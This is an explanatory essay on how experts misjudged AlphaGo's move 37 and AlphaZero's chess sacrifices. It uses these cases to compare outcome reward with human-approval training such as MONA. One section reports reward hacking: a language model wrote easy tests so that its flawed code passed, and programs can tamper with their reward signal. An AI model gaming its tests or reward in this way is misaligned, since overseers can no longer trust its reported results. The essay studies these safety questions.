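# When experts misjudge superhuman moves in Go and chess: what it shows about training AI on human judgment

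## What is the difference between rewarding a move and rewarding a result?

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol in Seoul. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a mistake to professional commentators, but AlphaGo won the game. "Move 37" has since become the standard example of experts misjudging a move by a machine that plays better than they do.

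The example also appears in AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing harm, because anyone training such a system has to choose what to reward. The designer can reward the program for its results, or have a person judge each step in advance and reward the steps that look good, regardless of what they lead to. Board games are convenient for comparing the two methods because nobody disputes who won.

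Go and chess reward only the final result, not the moves along the way. In Go, one player has black stones and the other has white. They add one stone to the board at a time, and each tries to fence off empty areas as territory and to capture enemy stones (Silver and Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo*). The player with more points at the end wins. In chess, a player wins by checkmate, an attack on the enemy king that the opponent cannot parry, and many games end in a draw. A player who captures a queen but is then checkmated still loses, and a Go stone far from the fighting may matter only when the fighting reaches it. A typical game lasts about 150 moves in Go and 80 in chess (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, writes in *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that about a hundred moves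 after move 37, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win.

### A game with seven counters

A much smaller game can introduce the terms. Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile of seven, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The first player can always win by leaving the opponent a multiple of three. To do this, the first player takes one counter, leaving six, then takes two whenever the opponent takes one, and one whenever the opponent takes two.

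A *policy* is the rule by which a player chooses a move in each position. "Leave a multiple of three" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin". The *value* of a position is the result a player can expect from it, which depends on how both sides play from there. A player who knows the rule of three is certain to win after leaving six counters. If both sides toss coins for the rest of the game, a player who leaves six counters wins about 59 times in 100, and one who leaves five wins about 44 times in 100.

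Now suppose that a learner takes one counter, leaving six. The opponent takes two, leaving four. The learner takes two, and the opponent takes the last two and wins. An *outcome reward* is a training signal for the final result, say +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so the learner receives −1. Its first move was the best available and its second let the opponent win, but the −1 does not distinguish them. Working out how much each earlier step contributed to the final result is the problem of *credit assignment*. A crude solution is to play many games, marking up every move in a won game and marking down every move in a lost one. This works without anyone knowing the rule about multiples of three. Even against opponents who choose by coin toss, taking one counter at the start wins so much more often than taking two that a few hundred games will show the difference.

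The alternative is to bring in a *rater*, a person or system whose judgments serve as the training signal. The rater gives each move a score before its results are known, and that score is the *approval*. How good the scores are depends on the rater's *foresight*, the ability to tell in advance how useful a step will prove. Take one rater who knows the rule of three and another who believes in grabbing as many counters as possible. They would score the lost game like this:

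| Learner's move | Result with best play by both sides | Outcome reward | Approval, rater who knows the rule | Approval, rater who likes to grab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes one, leaving six | Win | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Takes two, leaving two | Loss | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The knowledgeable rater can assign credit to the right moves in a single game. The other rater rewards bad moves and penalizes good ones, and more games will not correct this because the scores do not depend on who wins.

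### How AlphaGo and AlphaZero choose a move

AlphaGo's search uses two neural networks, large mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers. For a given position, the policy network gives each legal move a probability, and the value network estimates the chance of winning. Silver and colleagues first trained a policy network on 30 million positions from games on an online Go server, until it predicted the human player's next move 57% of the time.

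The search starts from the position on the board and simulates lines of play. At each turn, the program follows the move with the highest sum of its average result in earlier simulations and a bonus. The bonus is larger for moves that the policy network rates as probable, and it shrinks each time a simulation tries the move. When a line reaches the edge of what the search has explored, the value network estimates the chance of winning, and a faster, less accurate policy finishes the game. The program averages the estimate with the result of that game and uses the average to update its record for every move along the line. After many simulations, it plays the move it has tried most often.

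The policy network mostly determines which moves the search tries first. A move with a tiny probability can still be chosen, because good results in its first few simulations lead the search to run more. Something like this presumably happened with move 37. People often repeat that the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance, a figure that *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) traces to the policy trained on human games. The figure estimates how likely a strong human was to play the move, not how good the move was.

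The second stage of training used wins and losses. Versions of the policy network played more than a million games against each other, which is called *self-play*. The reward was zero for every move until the end of the game, then +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Silver and colleagues applied that one number to every move the player had made, so all the winner's moves became a little more likely and all the loser's a little less likely. This is the crude rule from the counter game, and the policy it produced beat the old one in more than 80% of their games. The researchers then had the new policy play 30 million more games against itself, took one position from each, and trained the value network to predict the winner from these positions.

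The finished AlphaGo went back to using the human-imitating network to propose moves. This network did that job better than the stronger self-play version, and the researchers presumed this was because humans pick a more varied set of promising moves. The value network came from the self-play version. Human habits therefore guided where AlphaGo searched, but its estimates of the positions it found were based on the results of games.

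AlphaZero, a successor that plays chess and the Japanese game shogi as well as Go, learned without human games. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules and started it from random play. A single network supplies both the move probabilities and the expected result. At the end of each self-play game, the program scores the final position −1, 0 or +1 for a loss, a draw or a win. Training moves the network's earlier estimates of the result towards that score, and its move probabilities towards the moves that the search favoured. The result affects the move probabilities indirectly, through the value estimates and then the search, but it is the only feedback on play from outside the program. Training uses no human opinion of any move. Within 24 hours AlphaZero was playing all three games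 at a superhuman level.

### Why reward steps at all?

The case for going back to human judgment despite that record starts from *reward hacking*, which means getting a high reward in a way the designer would not want. Most things people want from an AI system are less clearly defined than winning at chess, so the reward is usually an imperfect measure of them. A program that gets better at raising that measure may get worse at the task.

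Outcome reward makes this harder to catch when the trick takes several steps. It credits the earlier steps that led to a high score, which can include steps that spoiled the measurement. In one experiment in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a language model that wrote its own tests learned to write easy ones, which its poor code then passed. The usual remedy is to change the reward, but somebody must first notice the bad behaviour. *MONA* cites AlphaGo as evidence that programs trained this way can find strategies that even the world's top experts don't understand. Much other research tries to widen the range of strategies that human experts can understand, whereas Farquhar and colleagues propose training the program in a way that keeps it within that range.

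The method is called MONA, for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. *Myopic optimization* means training each step only on its own immediate score, so that later rewards do not affect it. The approval is non-myopic because the rater scores a step by how useful it looks for the rest of the task. David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper, explained why the two are combined in a 2025 interview with Filan, *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*. A program tampers with its reward signal because doing so makes a high reward easier to get later. Under MONA, that later reward does not count towards the tampering step, which gets a high score only if the rater approves of it at the time, and it will probably look strange to the rater. This works even if the rater does not recognise the trick, as long as they see no reason to score the strange step above an ordinary one.

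Neither part is enough alone. If a rater scores every step but training still adds up the scores over the whole task, an early step can earn credit for making later scores easier to get, and the incentive returns. If both the training and the scores are short-sighted, steps that only help later are undervalued. *Harness-G* (2026), a paper on programs that search for information, illustrates this with a question about a person's date of birth. The program has to identify the person before it can look up the date, but a score for immediate gain gives the first step about zero and the second 0.61. MONA therefore relies on the rater to look ahead when scoring each step.

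The rater also has to judge without seeing how things turned out. If approval depends on observed results, the rater passes those results back to the program. A rater who let every plan run to its end and scored the steps by the final reward would be recreating ordinary training on outcomes. It remains an open question how far approval can depend on results before the protection fails. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) set out to study this.

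Farquhar and colleagues allow approval to come from prediction markets or whole research projects, not just one person's first impression, and the program may explain its step before the rater scores it. They also point out that judging a plan is easier than coming up with one, so they expect that a program trained with MONA could outperform both humans and programs that only imitate humans.

The protection is only partial, because a program can still win approval for a single step by making it look better than it is. Filan asked Lindner about a related objection from the researcher Richard Ngo, that a rater who judges a step by imagining where it leads can also misjudge that outcome, and will then reward a bad long-term plan. The commentators on move 37 made the opposite mistake and undervalued a good move, but the safety worry is mostly about raters who overvalue a bad one.

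### What MONA's authors say about move 37

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a program trained with their method, MONA, will not learn excellent strategies that nobody understands, just as it will not learn harmful ones, because it learns only what its rater can see the point of. Their example is move 37, which they write would be "difficult, if not impossible, to achieve with MONA", because the foresight behind it surprised humans. They want the method ready for systems whose plans people can no longer follow. They do not recommend it for current systems, where they think people can still catch most reward hacking by watching for it.

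Earlier in the paper, Farquhar and colleagues use the move to make a different argument. They say that a human overseer could not have predicted how advantageous it was, and that it was very good, but only because "the reward in Go is perfectly specified". A program that wins at Go has won even if nobody understands its strategy, but in a messier task, a program that earns a high reward for an incomprehensible strategy may have found either something that humans missed or a flaw in the reward. Farquhar and colleagues do not think people can generally tell which has happened, or even notice that they need to ask.

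According to the two statements, approval would lose something real in Go, but Go is not a good guide to whether that loss is worth accepting elsewhere. Both could be right, but the first is a prediction, because Farquhar and colleagues did not train a Go program with MONA. They tested it on a coding task, on loan decisions and in a small grid world.

The famous misjudgments show that human foresight cannot replace outcome reward only if several assumptions hold. The commentator's surprised reaction has to be representative of what a careful rater would say with more time and an explanation to read. A program might miss move 37 and still beat Lee Sedol, so such errors have to be common or serious enough that training on approval would produce a much weaker player. The experts also have to err in the same direction, because otherwise asking more experts would fix the problem.

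## What did strong Go players say about move 37, and when did they change their minds?

The second game began at 1 p.m. Seoul time on 10 March 2016. AlphaGo had won the first game the day before and now played Black, so it moved first. Each player had two hours, followed by three 60-second overtime periods. Near the end of the first hour, AlphaGo played move 37, its 19th stone, in a largely open area on the right side of the board.

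Go players label the columns of the 19-by-19 board with letters from left to right (skipping I) and the rows with numbers from bottom to top. Lee had just put a white stone on Q11, on the fourth line from the right edge, to claim territory along that side. AlphaGo replied on P10, diagonally below Lee's stone and one line nearer the centre. Players call this diagonal approach from the centre side a shoulder hit.

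Shoulder hits were common, but usually against a stone on the third line. The defender then pushes along that line, and each new stone secures about two points of territory along the edge. In return, the attacker gets a wall of stones facing the centre. When the stone is on the fourth line, the defender gets three points per stone, which players thought was too much to give away. Territory near the edge is the easiest to surround, and 192 of the board's 361 points lie on the three lines nearest an edge. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, a blog post from the break between the second and third games, describes P10 as looking at first like a beginner's move that let White firm up the whole right side by playing Q10.

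The timing also looked odd. *The Sadness and Beauty of Watching Google's AI Play Go* (Tsai, 2016) quotes the journalist Cade Metz, who wrote that the move didn't seem to connect with what had come before. AlphaGo seemed to be abandoning a group of stones in the lower half of the board to play elsewhere.

### Who thought it was a mistake?

The British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* (2016) lists the commentators on DeepMind's English broadcast as Michael Redmond, a 9-dan professional (the highest rank), and Chris Garlock, a 3-dan player from the American Go Association. One called move 37, played at P10, "a very surprising move". The other chuckled and said, "I thought it was a mistake."

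Retellings often attribute the second line, "I thought it was a mistake," to Redmond. DevPulse's *Move 37* does this, but it also says Lee won the first game, which he lost. A reporter at the match described the first speaker as a very talented Go player, which fits Redmond, a ninth-dan professional, much better than Garlock, a third-dan amateur. So the first speaker was almost certainly Redmond, and the second was Garlock.

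According to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, Redmond thought somebody had transmitted the move wrongly. Such an error was possible, since Aja Huang of DeepMind was placing AlphaGo's stones by hand. Redmond put the stone on the demonstration board, then moved it somewhere else. He said a more normal move would have been P7, which supports the black stones in the lower right and prepares to dispute White's claim to the side.

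We can infer from Redmond's suspicion that he thought a strong player was unlikely to choose P10, but not how good he thought the move was, because he didn't yet believe that AlphaGo had played it. Once he accepted that it had, he called the move creative and said he didn't think he had seen it in a top player's game. Garlock's "mistake" could mean either a misplaced stone or a bad move. Neither commentator could say whether the move was good. Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* describes a similar sequence, with a commentator checking his screens for an error and saying, "I think we're seeing an original move."

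The report that professionals openly dismissed the move is much weaker evidence. It comes from emeraldemon's Go forum thread *Lee Sedol vs. Google DeepMind*. On the day of the game, a user called Shenoute mentioned seeing comments about a move that made Gu Li and other Chinese professionals laugh. They had supposedly put it at the level of a fourth- or fifth-dan professional, an insult to a player competing with Lee. Shenoute had not heard the laughter and wasn't sure which move had caused it, and asked whether it was the shoulder hit. Another user replied that Gu and the others might have to re-evaluate their criticism.

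Gu took AlphaGo seriously later. In September, Garlock (2016) reported in *DeepMind Publishes AlphaGo-Lee Sedol Commentaries After "Exhaustive Analysis"* that Gu had gone through all five match games with Fan Hui and another top professional, Zhou Ruiyang.

Fan, the European champion, lost 5–0 to AlphaGo in October 2015 and then became an adviser to its developers. He too found move 37 odd at first. He said that after about ten seconds he saw how it worked with the 18 black stones AlphaGo had already played, and he began calling it beautiful. This is the clearest case of an expert changing his mind before anyone knew the result. But Fan had spent five months playing against AlphaGo, so he had far more practice reading its moves than almost anyone else. He also gave this account to a reporter after AlphaGo had won.

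In *The story of AlphaGo*, Fan went further, saying that no experienced human player would have played the move. A user in the forum thread disagreed, pointing out that the Japanese professional Takemiya had pushed opponents down from the sixth line to build a huge centre, and would probably have approved of it. Humans had played in that spirit, even if nobody had played P10 in this position.

### Lee's quarter of an hour

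According to some accounts from the day, Lee left the room after seeing the move. In the documentary *AlphaGo*, he is already away from the board when AlphaGo plays it, and he sees the move when he returns. If the film has the order right, his absence isn't evidence that the move shocked him.

Lee's long think is better evidence. Metz put it at nearly 15 minutes, while *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* puts it at more than 15 of the 95 minutes he had left. Lee then pushed up towards the centre with P11 instead of firming up the right side with Q10. The blogger thought Lee felt he had to defend the upper part of the board. The professional An Younggil called move 37 "a rare and intriguing shoulder hit" and Lee's counter "exquisite".

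Nobody recorded what Lee thought during those minutes. He may have been working out how to punish a blunder, or he may have feared he had missed something. His choice of P11 suggests that he no longer saw P10 as a beginner's error, if he ever had. At the press conference afterwards, he said he was speechless and had never felt he was leading (*AlphaGo Scores Another Win to Go Up 2-0 Against Lee Sedol*, American Go E-Journal, 2016).

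### A 1 in 10,000 chance of what?

After the match, Google wrote that move 37 had "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human". The number came from the policy network that had learned to predict human moves. DeepMind's current page on AlphaGo has the looser phrase "a 1 in 10,000 chance of being used", which a reader could easily mistake for AlphaGo's chance of choosing the move, or even its chance of winning.

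That network was trained on online games, mostly by strong amateurs, so the 1 in 10,000 figure doesn't estimate how likely Lee or Redmond in particular was to play the move. A network that guesses the human move correctly 57% of the time can also be very inaccurate for very rare moves. Lee himself played a move to which Google gave the same 1 in 10,000 chance, his winning move 78 in the fourth game.

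AlphaGo could still choose a move with such a low probability because its search also counts results. In the version that Silver and colleagues published about six weeks before the match, a move's average result and its bonus combine into a score like this:

score = Q + 5 × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the move's average result so far, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. P is the probability from the policy network, N is the number of simulations the program has run from this position, and n is the number that tried this move. An untried move has a Q of zero.

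Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the program has run 40,000 simulations, half of them on a favourite move with a probability of 0.3 and an average result of 0.05. That move's bonus has shrunk to 0.015, so its score is 0.065. A move with a probability of 1 in 10,000 that the program has never tried scores 5 × 0.0001 × 200, or 0.1, so the program tries it next.

If the first try gives a value of 0.08, the bonus halves to 0.05 and the score is 0.13, so the program tries the move again. The bonus shrinks with more tries, but an average of 0.08 still beats the favourite's 0.05, so the move gets most of the later simulations. If the first try gives −0.1, the program doesn't try the move again for the next few hundred thousand simulations. Many other improbable moves also get a try, and most of them do badly. AlphaGo examined about 60,000 positions a second, so it had time to check them.

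Bailey (2017), in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, reasoned from the same design that the high estimate must have come from the value network, because the policy that played out the quick games was trained on human moves and would not have reflected what such a stone was worth. The value network is the likelier source, but "must" is a little strong, since quick games that start from a good position tend to go well even with ordinary moves. Bailey also pointed out that another training run might never have explored moves like this one, in which case AlphaGo would not have played it.

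### What later engines make of it

The move is not unusual for later programs. KataGo, an open-source engine released three years after the match, learned mainly through self-play. One of its recent networks gives P10 a probability of about 25% before any search, about 2,500 times the probability from the human-trained network. The move also involves no long forcing sequence that only a computer could calculate. The professionals lacked a feel for whether the resulting positions would be good over the next 50 or 100 moves.

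The analysis site AI Sensei ran the whole game through KataGo, a later engine, in *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019). KataGo would first make another exchange, meaning one move and the opponent's reply, and then play exactly the same shoulder hit that everyone had found so odd.

KataGo, however, doesn't rate P10 as a uniquely brilliant move. Its estimate of who is winning hardly changes over move 37 and the two or three moves that follow. It rates Lee's P11 as a good reply, and both players had alternatives of about the same value. The experts who doubted move 37 mistook one of several good moves for a poor one.

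### Did it win the game?

Demis Hassabis, in *The story of AlphaGo*, calls move 37 "the critical move that helped AlphaGo win the game", and DeepMind calls it pivotal on its page. The people who analysed the game at the time mostly did not see it as decisive. *Stonefight at the Goke Corral* says that move 37 did not win the game, and cites an expert commentary according to which Lee was ahead for several stretches afterwards. An Younggil also thought the lead had changed several times before the endgame, and he gave his highest praise to AlphaGo's moves 151, 157 and 159.

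In Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), a running log of the match, the Korean commentator Yoo Changhyuk blamed the defeat on Lee's mistakes in overtime. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (2016) pointed to the middle game, where AlphaGo had outplayed Lee in the centre, and put the final margin at a few points. A viewer's comment under *AlphaGo to Zero* (2020), a video in which Redmond reviews the game, recalls that Lee's own first regret was a later move in the lower left. The viewer also remembers that the Japanese professional Takao Shinji thought that fight had gone well for White, while Redmond's review favours Black. This account is second-hand, but it fits KataGo's estimate, which stays flat around move 37.

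None of these people could reliably judge the score. According to Hassabis, AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning had been high since the middle of the game, when the professional commentators still could not tell who was ahead. They may have thought the lead changed hands when it never did. The blogger noticed the problem at the time and asked who, apart from AlphaGo, could now check the commentators' opinions.

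Move 37 may have helped AlphaGo more by using up Lee's time than by improving its position. Lee spent about 15 minutes on his reply, roughly a sixth of his remaining time. By the end he was in his last overtime period and had to play each move within a minute, while AlphaGo was still in its first. If Yoo was right about the overtime mistakes, those 15 minutes could have mattered. But any strange-looking move, even a bad one, might have taken Lee as long to answer.

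Move 167 confused the commentators for another reason. It seemed to give Lee a fighting chance, and they called it a blatant mistake. But AlphaGo was trained to win by any margin, so it would choose a move that led to a win by one and a half points if that made victory more certain. Such a move can lose points, as a commentator counting them would notice, without being a mistake. An Younggil suggested afterwards that a slack-looking move might be "a declaration of victory".

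### Six stones on the second line

Baker and Fan (2017), in *Innovations of AlphaGo*, describe another game in which AlphaGo broke one of the first rules that Go players learn. According to a proverb, there is influence on the fourth line and territory on the third, but only defeat on the second. AlphaGo, playing Black, placed six stones along the second line on the right side. It gained only four points of territory, while White gained strength and influence. Baker and Fan write that most players "would reject this line in an instant".

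The six stones kept White's groups apart, which AlphaGo evaluated as worth what it gave up. Over the following moves, AlphaGo wore down White's influence from the top and the bottom until it had a winning advantage. The proverb compares the territory and influence each side gets nearby, but here the benefit came from the positions of White's groups relative to one another across the board.

This case is weaker evidence of expert error than move 37. Baker and Fan were writing for DeepMind and could see AlphaGo's evaluation, and they predict what players would think rather than report what anyone said during a game. But the case raises a problem that a single surprising move doesn't, because a rater who scores each move separately would have to approve six unattractive moves in a row. Marking down just the first might keep a learner from ever reaching the position where the plan works.

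### What a rater would have recorded

Suppose that a strong professional had been scoring AlphaGo's moves for training during the second game. This rater would know that P10 was no slip, so Redmond's first suspicion would not arise, and the choice would be between P10 and a normal move such as P7. The reactions in Seoul suggest scores like these:

| When | What experts thought | Likely score for P10 |
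|---|---|---|
| One minute | Looks wrong; P7 is more normal | Below P7 |
| Fifteen minutes | Creative, never seen before, value unclear; Lee has replied with care | About equal to P7, with low confidence |
| After the game | Beautiful, and perhaps the move that won | Far above P7 |

The score after one minute is wrong, and training on it would have made AlphaGo less likely to play the move. By fifteen minutes the error is mostly gone, although the rater has learned from Lee's behaviour as well as the board. If Fan remembered correctly, he would have given a high score after ten seconds, so a rater who knew the program well might have needed much less time.

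The last score would not count as approval, because the rater would already have seen AlphaGo win. It would also be too high by KataGo's estimate, which puts P10 about level with the alternatives. By waiting for the result, the rater would have replaced an underestimate with an overestimate. The cautious score at fifteen minutes would have been the most accurate of the three.

More study doesn't always settle whether a move is good, either. In *AlphaGo vs AlphaGo*, his commentary on a game the program played against itself, Fan assures readers that White's move 20 is "no misprint". Fan, Gu and Zhou worked through many variations after that move without reaching a definite conclusion about it.

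## What did chess players and older engines make of AlphaZero's sacrifices?

Chess engines score every position they analyse, so their errors are easier to measure than those of the people in Seoul, who put no number on how bad move 37 looked. AlphaZero beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess engines of the time, sacrificing material for no obvious return in several of the games. Anyone can run the same version of Stockfish on those positions today.

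Players count material by giving a pawn one point, a knight or a bishop three, a rook five and a queen nine. A player who makes a sacrifice gives up some of these points on purpose, usually after working out how to get them back. In the "Greek gift", for example, White captures a pawn next to the black king with a bishop, lets the king take the bishop, and then checks with a knight. *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) explains that White can follow each of Black's replies to checkmate or a gain of material. Players call this a combination, and a strong player can calculate it to the end.

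In a long-term sacrifice, a player gives up material for more space, more active pieces or an exposed enemy king, with no forced win to calculate. The player expects these advantages to outweigh the lost material over the next 20 or 30 moves. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), which also tested grandmasters on such ideas, includes an AlphaZero line in which White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, then goes on developing its pieces. In return, White gets a vulnerable enemy king, because Black has moved a pawn in front of it.

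Engines can miss combinations too, but more searching fixes that. *Chess AI* (2021) describes a puzzle with a forced checkmate 30 half-moves deep (a half-move is one player's turn). Stockfish 14 at first rated Black almost three pawns ahead. The winning line includes a knight sacrifice, and the engine searches less deeply after moves that lose material. Once it had searched far enough, its evaluation reversed. By contrast, after a long-term sacrifice, the search may stop long before the compensation becomes a countable gain, so the engine has to estimate the compensation's value.

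### Two matches and an argument about conditions

In December 2017, Silver and colleagues reported a 100-game match in which AlphaZero beat Stockfish 8, winning 28 games and drawing the other 72. AlphaZero played White, which moves first, in 25 of its wins. Stockfish ran 64 search threads, with one gigabyte of memory for positions it had already examined. Each program had one minute per move.

Stockfish's supporters thought the match was unfair. Tord Romstad, one of its original authors, called the results "not particularly meaningful" in a statement that Pineta copied to a chess forum in *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*. The fixed minute per move made Stockfish's code for spending extra time at critical points useless. The version was also a year old, and nobody had properly tested it with so many threads. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura, interviewed by Mike Klein for *Google's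 AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*, called the match "dishonest" because Stockfish had no book of prepared openings. He still expected that AlphaZero would have won a fairer match, but by a smaller margin.

A longer match, reported by Silver, Hubert and colleagues in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018), addressed most of these complaints. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. Stockfish used the settings from its 2016 championship win, with 44 processor cores and, according to the Chessprogramming wiki, 32 gigabytes of memory. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games, lost six and drew the rest. It also won matches against a newer version of Stockfish and one with a strong opening book.

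AlphaZero scored 64% in the first match and 57% in the second, counting a draw as half a point. The objections may therefore have had some merit, but the conditions don't explain why Stockfish lost. AlphaZero won even with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time. These results are good evidence that AlphaZero evaluated positions better overall, though any particular sacrifice could still have been unsound.

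### Did strong players call the sacrifices mistakes?

There is almost no evidence that chess players misjudged AlphaZero's sacrifices. DeepMind played the 2017 match in private and afterwards published ten games, all of them AlphaZero wins. Everyone outside DeepMind therefore knew that the sacrifices had worked when they first saw them, whereas Redmond and Garlock had to react to AlphaGo's move 37 before they knew how it would turn out.

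Chess players' reactions were mostly admiring. Peter Heine Nielsen, who coached the world champion Magnus Carlsen, said the games showed him how a superior species might play chess. Former world champion Garry Kasparov wrote in *Science* that he was pleased to see "a dynamic, open style like my own". Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan had more than two thousand games to study for their 2019 book *Game Changer*, which its publisher describes as an account of AlphaZero's strategies. All of them knew the results of the games. Nakamura complained about the opening book, not about any of AlphaZero's moves.

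None of this shows that strong players would have approved of the sacrifices in advance. A player who knows that White won the game has good reason to look for the point of a sacrifice, but might have called the same move a blunder if shown only the position.

In a later game, Stockfish itself gave up a piece for a pawn. Sadler, a grandmaster who had written a book about such sacrifices, writes that his first thought was "not overwhelmingly positive for White". Stockfish rated White more than three pawns ahead. Leela, an open-source engine built on AlphaZero's design and trained on the results of its own games, put White less than half a pawn ahead. The attack won, so both Sadler and Leela had underrated the sacrifice.

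In 1997, by contrast, Kasparov read too much into the moves of IBM's Deep Blue, which beat him in a match. In the second game, the computer passed up a chance to win a pawn and improved the position of its pieces instead. Kasparov thought the move was too good for a machine and hinted that a human had intervened. Klein reports that he later admitted he was wrong. In the first game, a strange rook move had puzzled Kasparov and his team, who concluded that Deep Blue must have seen a checkmate 20 or more moves ahead. According to Feng-hsiung Hsu, who helped build the computer, a bug caused the move.

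An expert who already believes that a machine calculates further ahead than people do can mistake its bad move for a good one, and a rater who made this mistake would reward the bad move.

### A pawn for a trapped bishop

In the eighth of the ten published games, AlphaZero, playing White, gave up a pawn. Klein ran several versions of Stockfish on the game and recorded their evaluations.

On move 12, Black captured a pawn on the square c4. If AlphaZero, playing White, had recaptured, Black's bishop on a6 would have taken the recapturing pawn, so White was a pawn down either way. AlphaZero advanced the pawn that could have recaptured, and Black protected the pawn on c4 by moving another to b5. That blocked the bishop's diagonal, and the bishop retreated to b7, where Black's own pawn on c6 shut it in.

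By move 22 each side had a queen, a rook and two bishops, and White had six pawns to Black's seven. Six of Black's pawns stood on light squares, the only squares its bishop on b7 could ever move to. Black could hardly free that bishop without weakening the pawns that protected its extra pawn. White had more space and could bring its queen and a pawn towards the black king.

On move 40, AlphaZero won back the pawn it had lost 28 moves earlier. Black resigned on move 68, when White had two connected pawns on their way to becoming queens and Black had no pawns left.

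Stockfish's own evaluations during the match are not in Klein's book. He ran each version for a few minutes on an ordinary desktop computer. The scores below are in pawns, and a minus sign means that Black is ahead:

| Position | Stockfish 8 | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| Before Black's 22nd move | −0.35 | +0.47 (Stockfish 14) |
| After Black's 23rd move | −0.38 | +0.91 (Stockfish 12) |
| A later endgame, with Black a pawn up | 0.00 | +1.04 (Stockfish 12), +1.12 (Stockfish 14) |

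At move 22, Black was a pawn up, but Stockfish 8 rated Black's advantage at only about a third of a pawn, which means it counted some compensation for White. Its evaluation barely changed over the next move and a half, and it still rated the endgame as equal. Stockfish 14, from 2021, rated White more than a pawn ahead in that endgame.

Stockfish 8 made its most damaging mistake on Black's 22nd move, when it moved its rook to a8. Stockfish 14 would have put the rook on d8, and it rates White's advantage at +1.00 after the move to a8. Stockfish 12 would have made the same mistake. It scored the position after the rook move as equal and detected White's advantage only a move later. AlphaZero's sacrifice had therefore gained White a modest advantage, which Stockfish 8 doubled by misjudging the position.

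Stockfish 14 may share some of AlphaZero's errors. Its evaluation comes from a small neural network, and Klein notes that the network's training used positions and scores from Leela, which shares AlphaZero's design. AlphaZero won the game, but that alone doesn't prove the pawn sacrifice was sound.

The tenth game has a more spectacular sacrifice and a messier record. A user posted the whole game in Lion's thread, *AlphaZero vs Stockfish*. AlphaZero, playing White, moved a rook and left a knight where Black's king could take it. After Black took the knight, AlphaZero was down a knight and a pawn, and it needed 20 moves to get the material back.

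In another thread, *AlphaZero SF game 10 Does Your Engine Find 29Qh3?*, which FWCC began in December 2017, users tried their own engines on the game. A program derived from Stockfish analysed the position ten moves after the sacrifice for 13 minutes and still rated it equal. Another, which its user had set to avoid draws, also started at equality but put White 1.30 pawns ahead within six minutes. A third engine chose the knight sacrifice in less than a second. One user thought weak moves by Black contributed a lot to the win. These informal tests used different computers and settings, but they suggest that some conventional engines could find AlphaZero's idea.

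### What the hand-written evaluation missed

Stockfish 8 evaluated a position by adding up features that people had written into the program:

evaluation = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + w₃f₃ + …

Each f is a feature, such as the balance of material or the number of squares a side's pieces can reach. Each w is a weight that sets how much the feature counts. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) lists terms for material, pawn structure, mobility, threats and space, among others. One term penalises a bishop when pawns on its own side stand on squares of its colour, so Stockfish 8 had a rule for the problem Black had in the eighth game.

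But a rule like this applies the same penalty in very different positions. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it subtracts 0.1 from Black's score for each pawn on the bishop's colour. With six such pawns the penalty is 0.6, so Black, a pawn up, is still 0.4 ahead. If the bishop can get out in a few moves, 0.6 may be too much. If it never gets out, and White attacks the king on the other side of the board, Black is in effect playing without a bishop, which is worth about three pawns. A simple sum gives both cases the same score unless somebody thinks of a feature that distinguishes them and adds it to the program.

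Search can make such an error worse. Stockfish assumes that each side will choose its best move at every turn, so it scores a move by the single position at the end of that line of play. If the evaluation overrates one such position, that error can decide the move. Silver and colleagues point out that AlphaZero instead averages its estimates over many positions, so errors tend to cancel out. AlphaZero also estimates the expected score of the game, a more useful unit because nobody has to decide how many pawns a trapped bishop is worth. Mackenzie, annotating another of the published games, explains that a 40% chance of winning and a 50% chance of drawing give an expected score of 0.65.

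Stockfish's developers did use results. They set the weights partly by hand and partly by automatic tuning, and they tested changes to the engine. But tuning can only change how much weight the engine gives to features that people have already written. Kasparov made a similar point in his *Science* article, writing that programs usually "reflect priorities and prejudices of programmers", a line that Hassabis (2018) shared.

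Stockfish 12 was the first release of the engine to evaluate positions with a neural network, and the better evaluation more than made up for a shallower search. Klein reports that the network was so much slower that search depth almost halved, yet the engine's rating rose by 80 points, enough to score about 61% against the old version.

The older engines also erred in the same direction. In the endgame from the eighth game, the much older Fritz 6 gave −0.66, Stockfish 8 gave 0.00 and Stockfish 11, the last release before the neural network, gave +0.25. Their average is about −0.14, more than a pawn below the two newer versions. This is a *shared error*, a misjudgment that most experts make in the same direction, so averaging their opinions does not remove it. A training scheme that averaged the three scores would still have rated the wrong side slightly ahead.

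Stockfish 8 was not a good stand-in for a grandmaster, though. It calculated far better than any person, but its evaluation contained only the knowledge that people had managed to put into rules. The programmer of another engine, Shredder, once asked a strong player what was wrong with one of its moves. The player could tell that the move was bad but couldn't give the programmer a rule, and Klein quotes the answer as "Nah, you just don't play like that".

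People could sometimes beat engines because of this difference. In a 2008 game against Nakamura, the engine Rybka had more material in a position where the pawns were locked together. It evaluated its position as better, so it avoided a draw, made a bad move and lost. A grandmaster judging the eighth game might well have seen that Black's bishop was doing nothing, even while Stockfish 8 still evaluated Black's position as better.

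## How typical are the famous cases?

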